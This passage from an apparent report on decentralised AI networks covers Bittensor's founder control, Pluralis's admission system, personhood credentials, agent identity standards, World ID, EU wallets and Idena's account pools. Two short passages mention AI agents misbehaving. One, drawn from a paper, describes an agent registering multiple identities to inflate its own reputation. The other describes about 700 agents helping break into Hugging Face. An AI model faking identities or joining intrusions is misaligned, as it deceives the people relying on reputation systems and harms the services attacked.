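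Covenant AI's exit therefore led to new rules for subnet owners, the dissatisfied party, well before any new limits on the Triumvirate. Other leading teams publicly promised to stay. TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit* reports that the team behind Chutes offered to help others adopt a blockchain contract that protects a subnet from sudden decisions by its founder.

### Can dissatisfied participants leave and copy the software?

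One of the two main arguments for founder control is that it is temporary. Its defenders say a young network needs somebody who can fix serious bugs quickly, and that a premature vote could hand the network to speculators. This is reasonable, but it is more convincing when founders give up power on schedule. Bittensor has removed one check, postponed its target by about a year and left its new review body inactive.

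The other argument is that the founders cannot abuse their power for long, because the software is open and unhappy participants can take a copy elsewhere. Covenant AI could take both its model and the network's code. Lidin and colleagues had published Covenant-72B's weights under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, and Bittensor's code is also free to copy. No keyholder could take back the model or what the team had learned, and Dare said the team would continue its research outside the network and announce new projects.

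The company could not take the subnets' places on Bittensor, their tokens or their claim to new TAO. TAO Daily's *Is Subnet 3 a Buy Right Now?* made this a selling point, telling investors they had bought a position in "Subnet Slot 3" rather than a share in Covenant AI. Steeves said his side had enough stake to move the ownership keys to other developers, and that he would keep the Templar name, which he said he had invented.

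Copying also worked against Covenant AI after it left. BlockEden.xyz reports that miners restarted all three subnets from the company's open code without a central operator, and treats this as evidence that Bittensor really is decentralised. The restart does show that the network could survive the loss of its best-known developer. But four days after the announcement, according to TAO Daily, Steeves himself, the founder known as Const, rebuilt Templar's subnet as Teutonic, the competition between rival models. Covenant AI had accused Steeves of controlling the network, and he was now running the subnet where it had trained its model.

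Someone who copied the whole blockchain would face a larger version of the same problem, because the copy would have a new token that nobody yet had a reason to buy, and so no money to pay miners. Gaspar adds that many miners are anonymous, which makes it harder for a departing team to bring them along. A team with investors can overcome this. Nous Research had previously wound down its subnet and raised money at a $1 billion token valuation, and Steeves alleged that Dare was also seeking funds. Threatening to leave therefore gives well-known developers real leverage, but it gives an ordinary miner or small token holder much less.

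### Gatekeepers and suppliers elsewhere

Agora, the system that trained Pluralis-8B, has no token whose ownership could become concentrated and no stake-weighted vote. But it has a gatekeeper, the Authorizer, which rejects altered software. Avraham and colleagues also have it check each machine's memory, connection and ability to reach other machines. It decides which stage of the model each machine works on and how many may join at a time. Pluralis can change the requirements during a run.

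An admitted machine receives a signed credential. Other machines check the signature themselves, so they don't have to consult the Authorizer every time they connect. But the credential soon expires, and Pluralis can exclude a machine by refusing to renew it or bar a contributor's whole account.

Some gatekeeping is hard to avoid when one unreliable machine can slow down many others. The Authorizer also protects contributors from saboteurs. Its rules could be public and an independent body could hear appeals, but the technical design requires neither. A contributor who disagrees with Pluralis can use the published code to start another run, but cannot join this one with modified software.

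The three cases spread different parts of control:

| | Bittensor | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | Miners own theirs; the Rao Foundation runs the blockchain's | Independent participants, at most 20 per round | Outsiders and Pluralis |
| Software | Open code; two of three keys can change the live version | Open code from Covenant AI | Open code from Pluralis; altered copies refused |
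| Admission | Open, within each subnet's rules | Open to anyone with eight B200s; a validator selected the updates | The Authorizer |
| Money | Flows of stake set each subnet's income | New tokens from Bittensor | No token payments needed to run the system |
| Rules | The Triumvirate | Covenant AI, within Bittensor's rules | Pluralis |

Suppliers also have power over these networks. Covenant-72B's participants each needed their own storage at Cloudflare, which Lidin and colleagues chose for its fast uploads and file distribution. This meant that one American company could have interrupted the run by closing accounts, either by its own choice or on a government's order. Cloudflare had no say in the training itself, though, and a later run could switch to another company that sells similar storage or use several at once.

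Replacing the chip supplier is much harder. Covenant-72B's participants all needed Nvidia chips, and Agora's software shuts a machine down after a failure in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. A network can have hundreds of independent owners who all bought from the same company, which relies on the same manufacturer in Taiwan. Existing machines would keep running after a dispute, because suppliers cannot easily take back chips they have sold. But suppliers decide who gets the next generation and at what price, and a government can limit those choices for every network at once by restricting exports.

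## How does open identity work, and what could it change in AI?

If a network gives every account one vote, one person can open a thousand accounts and outvote everybody else. Weighting votes by tokens prevents this Sybil attack but gives rich participants the most influence. Open identity could let a network count people instead, without learning who they are. The cryptography for this exists, but it is harder to establish who is a distinct person, which has to be done outside the computer.

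### Why cheap agents make Sybil attacks worse

Fake accounts were a problem long before modern AI. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on internet regulation in 2017, bots sent nearly 18 million of them, according to *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that AI removes the main limit on such attacks, human labour. AI-run accounts are becoming harder to distinguish from people and cheaper to run in large numbers.

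The usual defences are weakening as a result. AI can solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and can fake a selfie of someone holding a driving licence. Phone numbers were already a poor check because people can buy virtual ones in bulk.

Websites can't block all automated visitors without losing some legitimate ones. By June 2026, bots were making about 58% of requests for web content, according to Cloudflare data in The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*. Some of those bots are AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as shopping for their users. A shop wants those users' business, but it also wants to know whether a hundred agents represent a hundred customers or one.

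Agents can fool each other in the same way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that registers several identities and uses them to raise its own reputation score, so that other agents will trust it.

### Keys, identifiers and credentials

Open identity starts with a pair of numbers called keys. A person's device picks a private key, which is kept secret, and calculates a public key from it. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the public key to the private one. The person can sign a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

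A decentralised identifier (DID) gives those keys a lasting name. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, adopted the first version of the DID standard in July 2022. *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2026), a newer version, became a candidate standard in March 2026. A DID is a short line of text such as "did:example:123456789abcdefghi". The middle part names the system that stores the record, and the last part identifies the owner's entry. Software looks up the entry and finds a document with the owner's public keys.

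People can create as many DIDs as they like without a company's permission, so DIDs alone do nothing to stop a Sybil attack.

A verifiable credential is a set of claims about a person, signed by an issuer such as a university. The holder keeps the credential on a phone and shows it to a verifier, which checks the signature against the issuer's public key. The issuer does not have to take part after signing. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), the current W3C standard, warns that a valid signature does not make a claim true, so the verifier still has to decide which issuers to believe.

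A simple signed credential also has a privacy problem. If a person shows the same signature to a forum and a pharmacy, the two can compare records and tell that it belongs to the same person.

### Proving something without showing it

Zero-knowledge proofs, which can verify a model's work without exposing its weights, can also prevent this kind of tracking. They let somebody prove that they know a private key without revealing it. In a toy example, Ana's private key is 7 and her public key is 13, the remainder when 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128, is divided by 23.

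1. Ana picks a random number, 4, and sends the remainder of 2<sup>4</sup> divided by 23, which is 16.
2. The forum replies with a random challenge, 3.
3. Ana multiplies the challenge by her private key, adds her random number and sends the result: 4 + 3 × 7 = 25.
4. The forum checks that 2<sup>25</sup> and 16 × 13<sup>3</sup> leave the same remainder. Both leave 8.

The check works because, for a base *g*, a private key *x*, a random number *r* and a challenge *c*,

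$$g^{\,r+cx} = g^{r}\times (g^{x})^{c}.$$

The forum receives 25 but cannot separate Ana's key from the random number she added. Someone without the key could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance. With numbers this small, the forum could find the key by trial and error, but real systems use numbers dozens of digits long.

This version still reveals to the forum which public key is Ana's. More elaborate proofs hide that too, by showing that she knows the private key for one of the public keys on an issuer's list without revealing which one.

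To stop her from voting twice, the forum also needs a nullifier. This is a code that Ana's phone calculates by putting her private key and the name of the vote through a hash function *H*:

$$\text{nullifier} = H(\text{private key},\ \text{forum},\ \text{vote}).$$

The same inputs always give the same code, but nobody can recover the key from it. The whole process, based on the outline by Adler and colleagues, could run as follows:

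1. Ana's phone creates her two keys.
2. She shows her passport to an issuer. The issuer checks that nobody has used that passport to enrol before, marks its number as used, and adds her public key to its list. It doesn't have to record which key belongs to which passport.
3. When the forum holds a vote, her phone calculates the nullifier.
4. The phone sends her vote, the nullifier and a proof. The proof shows that she knows the private key for some key on the list, and that the nullifier came from that same private key.
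5. The forum checks the proof and looks for the nullifier among those it has already received. If it is new, the forum counts the vote and stores the code.

If Ana tries to vote again, her phone produces the same nullifier and the forum rejects it. In the next vote her nullifier will be different, so nobody can use the nullifiers to link her two ballots. Even an issuer that secretly kept her name with her public key could not calculate her nullifiers, because that requires her private key.

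The forum could also leave the name of the vote out of the formula. Ana would then have the same code on every visit, which would work as a pseudonym and let the forum enforce a ban against her. But the forum could also use the code to connect everything she did there.

The mathematics doesn't hide Ana's browser or internet address, which may still identify her. If she loses her phone, an issuer that kept no record won't know which key to cancel, so credentials may need to expire quickly. She could also sell her credential or pass checks on behalf of bots. But a buyer would get only one vote per credential, which makes a large attack much more expensive than one using free accounts.

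### Establishing that someone is a distinct person

All of this depends on the issuer's check in step 2. The main methods fail in different ways.

| Method | How it catches duplicates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government documents | The issuer accepts each document once | About 850 million people have no official ID |
| Biometrics | The issuer compares each new scan of an iris, palm or fingerprint with earlier ones | The scanners must be trustworthy, and the data is sensitive |
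| Vouching | Existing members confirm that they know the applicant | One person can join through several separate circles of friends |
| Simultaneous tests | Everyone takes a test at the same time, so nobody can take two | AI may be able to take the test |

Identity documents are the easiest place to start because governments have already checked who the holders are. Many passports contain a chip with signed data that lets a private issuer confirm the passport is genuine, but the government still decides who gets one.

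Biometrics can allow an identity system to include people without identity documents, but checking whether someone has already enrolled is much harder than unlocking a phone. A phone compares a face with one stored face, while an issuer must compare each applicant with everyone already enrolled. With 20 million people enrolled and a false match in one of every million comparisons, a new applicant would wrongly match about 20 of them. To wrongly reject only 1% of applicants, the issuer would need a false match rate of about one in 2 billion.

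Vouching is better at showing that somebody exists than that they have joined only once. Issuers can look for suspicious patterns in who knows whom, or combine vouching with another method.

Simultaneous tests rely on people being able to do only one thing at a time. *Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) proposes tasks that people must finish within a time limit and that AI should find difficult. AI has learned to solve many CAPTCHAs, so any online version may not last long. Meeting in person avoids that problem because an AI cannot turn up, but everyone has to travel to a meeting at the same hour.

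### The personhood credentials proposal

In August 2024, Adler and 31 co-authors proposed combining these checks with the cryptography in a "personhood credential". Each issuer would give a person at most one credential, and nobody could trace its use across websites, even if the issuer and the websites worked together. At the time, AI could not pass as a human offline or break the best cryptography, and the proposal relies on both limits. Its three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI and Microsoft, whose products add to the problem the credential is meant to solve.

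The proposal is for several competing issuers rather than one worldwide register. A person could then hold a few credentials, but not thousands. Suppose a forum accepts credentials from five issuers, and 1,000 honest members each use one. An attacker who collects all five gets five votes out of 1,005, or about 0.5%. That is tolerable for a discussion forum but might not be for a close election or a cash payment, where the organiser would then have to rely on one issuer or find a way to detect people enrolled with several.

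Researchers and companies have taken up parts of the idea. A follow-up study, *Personhood Credentials* (2025), interviewed 23 people in the United States and Europe about what they wanted from such a system. Most had a degree and a technology background, so their views are a poor guide to what the wider public wants.

In June 2026, Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) with Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Shopify. A website where a visitor has an established history would issue anonymous tokens, which the visitor's browser could show to other sites. The Next Web reports that the partners gave no launch date. PACT is designed to do less than a personhood credential. It is meant to show that a person is behind a visit, which could replace a CAPTCHA, but a fair vote also requires evidence that the person has not already voted.

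World ID, from the company Tools for Humanity, comes closer to the original proposal. In November 2026 the company claimed more than 40 million users and said it had verified nearly 20 million in person.

### What a website needs to know about an agent

Proof of personhood doesn't carry over to AI agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that an agent has no body to scan and that anyone can easily copy it. Two copies could count as one agent or two. For most purposes, it is more useful to ask whom an agent works for and what that person has allowed it to do.

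Cloudflare illustrates the problem with Ezra, an imaginary assistant who runs errands for four clients. If a bank catches one client guessing passwords through Ezra, it can only ban Ezra, which also locks out the other three. A popular AI agent may act for millions of people. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* describes Trusted Agent Delegation, the solution the two companies proposed on 5 November 2026. Under it, websites could ask for more identification as the risk rises, from none to a lasting identifier for one real person.

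Different tools answer different parts of the question:

| What the website wants to know | Example of a tool | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which company provides the agent? | Web Bot Auth, in which the agent signs its requests | In use; the standard is unfinished |
| Which of the agent's users sent this request? | A coded user ID from Cloudflare | Early access |
| Is there a distinct person behind it? | World ID | In use |
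| Did that person approve this action? | x401, from the identity company Proof | Launched in October 2026 |

Web Bot Auth can confirm an agent's provider but not whether the user authorised a purchase, as Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* explains. x401 addresses this gap by having the user's own digital wallet sign the exact terms. According to the company's announcement, PYMNTS's *Proof launches x401 so AI agents can prove who they represent*, the signature becomes invalid if the agent changes the amount or the recipient. This gives strong protection, but people who have to approve every small step may stop reading what they sign.

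### Giving an agent authority and taking it back

A user can also approve a range of actions in advance. Suppose a firm lets an employee spend $5,000, the employee lets an agent spend $500, and that agent lets a second agent spend $100 of that. Each grant is a signed credential that states who gave the authority, who received it, what it covers and when it ends. A shop that deals with the second agent checks the whole chain. No grant may exceed the one above it, and if the firm cancels the employee's authority, both agents lose theirs.

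The shop must also find out quickly about cancellations. It can check a central register each time, as online services in Finland do to confirm that one person may act for another. The answer is up to date, but the register's operator sees every request, and no checks work if the register fails. A credential that the agent carries is more private and works offline, but the shop may not know that somebody cancelled it an hour ago. Making the credential expire after a few minutes or hours limits the damage.

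In Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank rates existing public digital ID systems as strong at confirming who approved an action, partly able to show whom an agent represents, and weak at proving that somebody may act for a company. There is not yet a way to check whether a specific action falls within an agent's authority.

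Several bodies are working on standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice in February 2026 and received about 650 replies. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that NIST is still looking for baseline requirements. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, started a group in July that prepares proposals for other bodies to turn into standards. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) presents an open framework. If these efforts produce incompatible systems, large platforms could keep their advantage because their logins already work in many places.

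### ERC-8004, a public register of agents

ERC-8004 instead uses public registers on a blockchain that anyone can join. It launched on Ethereum, a widely used blockchain, on 29 January 2026. An identity register gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. A reputation register stores ratings from clients. A third register would hold independent checks of an agent's work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses data from three blockchains up to mid-May, reports that no register of this third kind was in live use by then.

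| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers who appeared to be part of a Sybil attack | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid ratings once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

By these percentages, only about 12,000 of the 173,000 registered agents offered a working service. A running count in *AI Agents in the Ethereum Ecosystem (ERC-8004)* (Lehmann, 2026) has reached 1.17 million registrations, but registrations are a poor guide to how much agents are used.

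The ratings were no more reliable. ERC-8004 stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do so from another wallet. The median cost of faking or ruining a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the reputation register cannot serve as a sign of trust in its current form. In July, 0G Labs (2026) still described the standard as a draft, so its developers can change it.

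One remedy is to require evidence that a reviewer paid for the service. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that blockchains are good at letting outsiders check a specific claim, such as a payment, but don't show that an agent is trustworthy overall. But an owner with two wallets can pay itself and lose only the transaction fee.

Personhood credentials would address the weakness more directly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving each person at most one root credential and tying all of their agents to it. If every review of an agent carried a nullifier, a code that is the same for all of one person's wallets, reviews from a thousand wallets with one owner would count as one. The register would then be only as reliable as the credential issuers.

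### Taking an account and its history elsewhere

Open identity could weaken AI companies' power to set terms by making it easier to leave a provider. Someone who has used one assistant for years may have taught it their preferences and built up a long record of work. Having to start again elsewhere discourages them from leaving, and the provider can take advantage of that.

W3C (2022) compared DIDs with mobile phone numbers, which people in many countries can now keep when they change phone companies. The comparison is only partly right, because a DID would let two AI providers recognise the same customer but would leave the customer's conversations and preferences on the old provider's computers. To make these portable, the old provider would have to export them in a form its rivals could read. If the customer also wanted to bring a reputation, such as a record of paying bills or following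 rules, the old provider would have to sign it and the new one would have to trust it. Companies have little reason to help customers leave, so this cooperation would probably require a law or strong pressure from customers.

Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) and credentials are finished standards, and portability is one of the stated goals of DIDs, but the standards do not require anyone to hand over a customer's history. ERC-8004 is an attempt at portable reputation for agents. Any service can read its ratings, but so far most of them are not worth transferring.

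### Votes and benefits for people instead of tokens

Proof of personhood could also change who governs a decentralised network. If each verified person had one vote, somebody with 10% of the tokens in a network of 10,000 people would have 0.01% of the votes. Votes based on the square root of a person's tokens would become workable too, because the network would count all of one owner's wallets together.

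A vote of verified people matters only if those who control the software accept the result. In Bittensor, such a vote would change little while two of three keyholders could still alter the live system. Equal votes also wouldn't make people better informed, since each person would have even less chance of changing the outcome.

Sharing money by person also gives people a reason to buy or steal credentials. If a network divided $1 million a year equally among 10,000 people, each credential would be worth $100 a year. Larger payments would attract more fraud, which the issuer would have to resist. The network would also need a lasting source of income.

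AI companies have already commissioned public consultations on how their models should behave. Adler and colleagues suggest that personhood credentials could protect these consultations from fake participants, but describe such uses in governance as speculative. Some proof-of-personhood projects were created to hand out cryptocurrency or votes within a blockchain. Giving verified people binding control over a major AI system, or a regular share of its profits, would go much further and is still only a proposal.

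### Answering for an agent without a platform's login

Open identity may first affect which AI agents websites let in. Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, from its marketplace in 2026. On 11 November, United Airlines said it would block unauthorised agents after some had exposed sensitive information and made unintended purchases, according to Biometric Update's *Indicio*. Delta lets agents book through customers' accounts but holds the customers responsible.

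If websites admit only agents from a few approved companies, the websites' customers will have to use those companies' AI. A credential that belongs to the user could prevent this. For example, Ana might run an open-weight model on her own computer, and it could show an airline the same evidence of her identity and consent that an OpenAI agent would. The airline could then hold her responsible without relying on an AI company's login.

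That would require websites that accept credentials from many issuers, clear rules on who pays when an agent makes a mistake, and a procedure for complaints. Trusted Agent Delegation expects an agent's operator to act against abusive users, much as email companies act on reports of spam. Ana's home agent has no operator except Ana, so the rules would have to cover people who run their own agents. A shop could still block a rival's agent for commercial reasons, however good the agent's credentials were.

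Businesses are already trying parts of this system, including signed requests and x401. The common framework is still a proposal. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the coalition behind the framework has not named its members.

Knowing who is responsible for an agent also doesn't make the agent safe. World Bank and ITU specialists cite the July 2026 attack in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents helped break into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Better credentials might have helped investigators trace the agents' actions, but the attack happened even though all of these agents belonged to a known company.

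## Does open identity spread power, or move it to whoever issues the credentials?

Cryptography can let a website count people without learning their names, but somebody still has to decide who gets a credential. Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020) ask who verifies the verifier in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, a review of proof-of-personhood systems. One company makes most of the important decisions in World ID, the largest such system, while governments make them for state digital wallets. Having several issuers would weaken each one's power, but people can also lose control of their credentials to someone who never issued any, as happened in Idena, a smaller network.

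### The size of World ID

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Alex Blania co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company behind World ID. They launched World ID in 2023 as part of a cryptocurrency project called Worldcoin. A device called the Orb scans people's irises to catch anyone who signs up more than once. In the early years, people received tokens for being scanned, and the founders talked of using the system to pay everyone a basic income.

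By July 2026 the project had more than 39 million users, according to Asianet Newsable, but Orbs had verified only about 18 million of them. World ID had also produced about 475 million proofs, each a single use of a credential, or an average of about 26 per verified person. Some reports give the number of uses as the number of users. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* refers to 450 million users, but the company's April announcement on Business Wire (2026) gives that figure as the number of times people had used World ID.

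World had verified less than 2% of its original target of a billion people when Tools for Humanity announced layoffs in June 2026. The company had more than 500 employees and did not disclose how many would lose their jobs, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (2026). Its heads of security and of legal affairs and privacy had already left in the months before, InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026) reports. A shortage of scanners had also slowed growth. "We've been Orb-constrained," the chief business officer, Trevor Traina, told Time, according to Futurism's *Sam Altman's Eyeball Scanning Company Now Laying Off Workers*.

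The company then turned to business customers. World ID stays free for individuals, but applications that check it will pay a fee. Partners include Tinder, Zoom, DocuSign and Okta, a company that manages employees' logins. In October 2026 World added tools for the finance industry. UA.News' *Zoom і фінансові компанії додадуть перевірку World ID* lists the investment firms Bain Capital and VanEck among the adopters, while Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026) does not name any banks. Bain Capital has invested in the project, so its adoption is weak evidence of outside demand.

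### Who controls World ID

Tools for Humanity decides where people can find an Orb. Under its June plan, it will concentrate on the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and reduce its presence in most other markets. That may be sensible for a company that needs revenue, but people in countries it leaves could lose the chance to enrol, however open the technical standards are. The company plans self-service Orbs, which would need fewer staff, but it would still choose where to put them.

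The software is more open. The company's chief product officer, Tiago Sada, says anyone can audit the protocol's code, and *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* (McConvey, 2026) describes tools that other developers can use for their own zero-knowledge proofs. But a rival who copies the code cannot issue credentials that Zoom or Tinder will accept as a World ID. The valuable parts are the list of people already enrolled and the partners' willingness to trust it.

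The World Foundation, a non-profit, oversees the protocol and sells its token, WLD. In July 2026 it raised $52.5 million by selling tokens to investment firms, which cannot resell them for a year (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). The foundation aims to turn World into an open, decentralised protocol (PYMNTS, 2026, *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions*), but this is still a plan, as is Bittensor's vote for token holders.

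Even then, someone would have to make the scanners. In his 2023 essay *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, warned that whoever builds the Orbs could insert a backdoor and create any number of fake people. Decentralised software could not prevent this, because it receives only the code the device sends and cannot tell whether a real eye produced it. Buying Orbs from several manufacturers would end one company's monopoly, but a single dishonest manufacturer could then flood the system with fake identities.

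### What regulators have ordered

Authorities in several countries have restricted World's scanning, mainly over consent and the right to have data deleted.

| Authority | Date | Order | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain's data protection agency | March 2024 | Stop collecting data and block the use of existing records, for up to three months | Complaints about poor information, the scanning of minors and no way to withdraw consent |
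| Bavaria's data protection authority, the lead regulator in the EU | December 2024 | Offer a proper deletion procedure and erase some earlier records | People could not fully exercise their right to erasure |
| Brazil's data protection authority | January 2025 | Stop paying people for scans | Payment could undermine free consent |
| Kenya's High Court | May 2025 | Delete the biometric data within seven days | No valid consent or adequate assessment of the risks |

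In November 2025, Thailand shut down the scanning operation and ordered the company to delete biometric data, according to Biometric Update. The company has also met resistance from regulators in Hong Kong, Portugal and South Korea.

Tools for Humanity accused the Spanish agency of circumventing EU law and making misleading claims about its technology, but a Spanish court refused to lift the order. Brazil's authority rejected the company's appeal. The company also appealed against the Bavarian decision, arguing that its records are no longer personal data because it splits each iris code into encrypted pieces held by separate organisations. If a court accepts that the pieces are anonymous, the right to erasure would not apply to them.

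This dispute is built into any system that allows one credential per person, because the system has to keep data on everyone who has enrolled to catch duplicates. Suppose a forum bans a user, who then has their iris code deleted and enrols again. The system would treat them as a new person, and they could return to the forum with a clean record. But if the system keeps the data permanently, people cannot fully withdraw, even if they enrolled as minors or because they needed the money.

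The orders show that governments can limit a private issuer, at least within their borders. They have not driven World out everywhere, since Germany and South Korea are among its five priority markets.

### State wallets

A government wallet replaces the private issuer with a public one. Under a 2024 law, every EU country must offer its residents a free European Digital Identity Wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is a phone app that holds official credentials, such as a driving licence or proof of age, and lets its owner share only the details a website needs.

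The law sets several limits on power for which World's users must rely on the company's promises. Using the wallet is voluntary, and services may not disadvantage people who refuse it. The wallet's provider may not track where people use it, and websites must register and declare what information they intend to request. Very large platforms must also accept the wallet if a user asks to log in with it. This could reduce reliance on Google and Apple logins, although most people will run the wallet on a phone that uses one of those companies' software.

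Italy had made a forerunner of the wallet available nationwide by December 2024, while Germany's government announced a launch date of 2 January 2027, just after the deadline. Many private services do not have to accept the wallet until late 2027, so a country could meet the first deadline before people can use the wallet widely. Digital credentials elsewhere have sometimes spread slowly. Biometric Update reports that the United Kingdom's digital Veteran Card had 23,000 downloads in its first year. Australia was due to open its government identity system to private businesses on 1 December 2026.

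The EU wallet is better suited to identifying people than to counting them anonymously. In its standard formats, a credential carries a signature that the issuer has already seen, so the issuer and a website could work out who had visited by comparing records. Giving each wallet a batch of single-use credentials stops two websites from matching signatures, but the issuer could still help a website identify its visitors. Zero-knowledge proofs could prevent this, and the law encourages countries to adopt them but does not require it.

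The table compares World ID and the EU wallet with vouching by existing members.

| | World ID | European wallet | Vouching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse a credential? | The company that places the Orbs, or a government that bans them | The national government | Existing members |
| Who can revoke it? | Whoever runs World's register | The issuing authority or wallet provider | Members who withdraw their support |
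| Who could track its use? | Anyone who obtains the user's private key | An issuer and a website that compare records | Members who know which account is whose |
| Who may be left out? | People with no Orb nearby, or with damaged eyes | People without legal status or a suitable phone | People with few connections |

Under any of these systems, websites and employers can exclude people by accepting only one kind of credential. UA.News reports that finance companies plan to put Orbs in their offices so that staff can enrol, and that companies using Zoom will decide which calls require verification. World says that not every check needs an iris scan. It offers two lower levels, one based on official documents and the other on a selfie, but it still controls all three kinds of check.

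### Buterin's case against one identity per person

In his 2023 essay, Buterin treated biometrics as a useful way to start and looked to networks of personal connections in the longer term. In *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025), he goes further and argues that most of the danger comes from the rule of one identity per person. The risks are much the same whether the system relies on irises or passports, and perfect cryptography would not remove them.

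One risk is the loss of pseudonymity. Today an ordinary person can open about five Google accounts and use one for work and another to discuss an illness or criticise the government. A social network that demanded proof of personhood could allow each person only one account, and a single slip could then expose everything they had posted there. AI makes exposure more likely because it can match writing style and posting times across accounts.

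Coercion is another danger. Anyone who obtains a person's private key can calculate that person's code for every website and find all their accounts. A government could demand the key at the border, or an employer could make disclosure a condition of a job. Buterin notes that the United States has already begun to require visa applicants to make their social media accounts public. An applicant can leave out an ordinary account, but under a strict one-per-person system the official knows that a complete list exists.

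A system could make coercion harder by requiring the website's help to calculate each code, so that users could not reveal an account on their own. But the website would have to keep a service running to do this, and a government could pressure the website too.

Mistakes also do more harm under a strict rule. An injury can make an iris unreadable, a stateless person may have no passport, and a person with two citizenships may have two passports. A hostile government could print millions of valid passports for people who do not exist. If a website accepts only one form of identity, people who lack it have no alternative.

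Charging for accounts would avoid identity checks altogether, but a rich attacker could buy influence in bulk. Buterin looks for a middle course, in which the first identity is cheap and each further one costs more. If resources bought votes, a voter with ten times the resources of another would have ten times the voting power and, as with token votes, ten times as much to gain. The incentive to influence the result would therefore be 100 times as large. To offset this, *N* identities should cost

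$$C(N) = cN^2, \qquad\text{so that the } N\text{th identity alone costs}\quad c(2N-1).$$

If one identity costs $1, two cost $4 in total, ten cost $100 and a hundred cost $10,000. Someone who wants a second account for privacy can easily afford it. But if each identity brings in $20, an attacker has no reason to buy an eleventh, which would add $21 to the total.

No system meets this standard exactly, but Buterin thinks many overlapping issuers would come close. Most people can get one or two forms of identity, while a third or fourth takes more effort. Someone whose eyes the Orb cannot read may have a passport. An official who demands to see all of a person's identities cannot know how many that person has. These advantages disappear if one issuer gains nearly the whole market, because websites can then insist on its credential. In Buterin's view, that much success for World would therefore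 be a problem even if the company behaved perfectly. He would prefer projects like World to supply the first members of a much larger network of people who vouch for one another.

### How Idena's accounts came under others' control

Both the one-per-person systems and Buterin's alternative assume that the person who earned a credential is the one who uses it. In *Compressed to 0*, Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) tested that assumption using records from Idena, a blockchain intended to give every person one vote and an equal reward. The records run from its launch in August 2019 to May 2022.

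Idena used simultaneous tests instead of biometrics. Every one to three weeks, all its members logged on at the same moment and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed photographs that formed a story in one order but not in another. Bots failed to create accounts during this period, but a very quick person could hold two accounts or, very rarely, three.

The network also made accounts hard to sell. It locked away 20% of each member's rewards, and anyone with the account's private key could withdraw that money, which closed the account. A buyer therefore risked the seller keeping a copy of the key and emptying the account after the sale.

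Operators found it easier to pay people to take part than to buy their accounts. Groups of accounts began sending their rewards to a single wallet at the same moment, which suggested that one operator held all their keys. In December 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's team about a "human pool" of more than 500 people who were paid in local currency to solve the puzzles. Some operators hid the keys by giving altered software to participants, who may not have known they had an account to control. Ohlhaver and colleagues call this practice puppeteering.

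The median reward was $14 for about 15 minutes of work, including preparation. At the median local wages the study uses, 15 minutes of labour cost about 55 cents in Russia and 18 cents in Indonesia. An operator who paid those wages could claim more than $13 of each reward, although a fifth of it stayed locked while the account was open.

In March 2021 Idena tried to bring the pools into the open by letting members delegate their accounts to an operator. This also made pools cheaper to run. If *a* is the number of accounts, *c* and *m* are the two kinds of reward, *t* is the cost of a participant's time and *n* is the cost of keeping a computer online, the operator's profit changed from

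$$a(c+m-t-n) \qquad\text{to}\qquad a(c+m-t)-n.$$

An operator with 1,400 accounts now needed one computer instead of 1,400. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of accounts that people ran alone fell from 62% to 27%. Pools with more than 15 accounts grew from 22% to 61%. This was the position on 7 May 2022, shortly after the network had peaked at 15,778 accounts:

| | Accounts | Rewards | Votes |
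|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts run alone | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| Pools of more than 15 | 61% | 70% | 2.4% |
| Smaller pools | about 12% | about 12% | about 9% |

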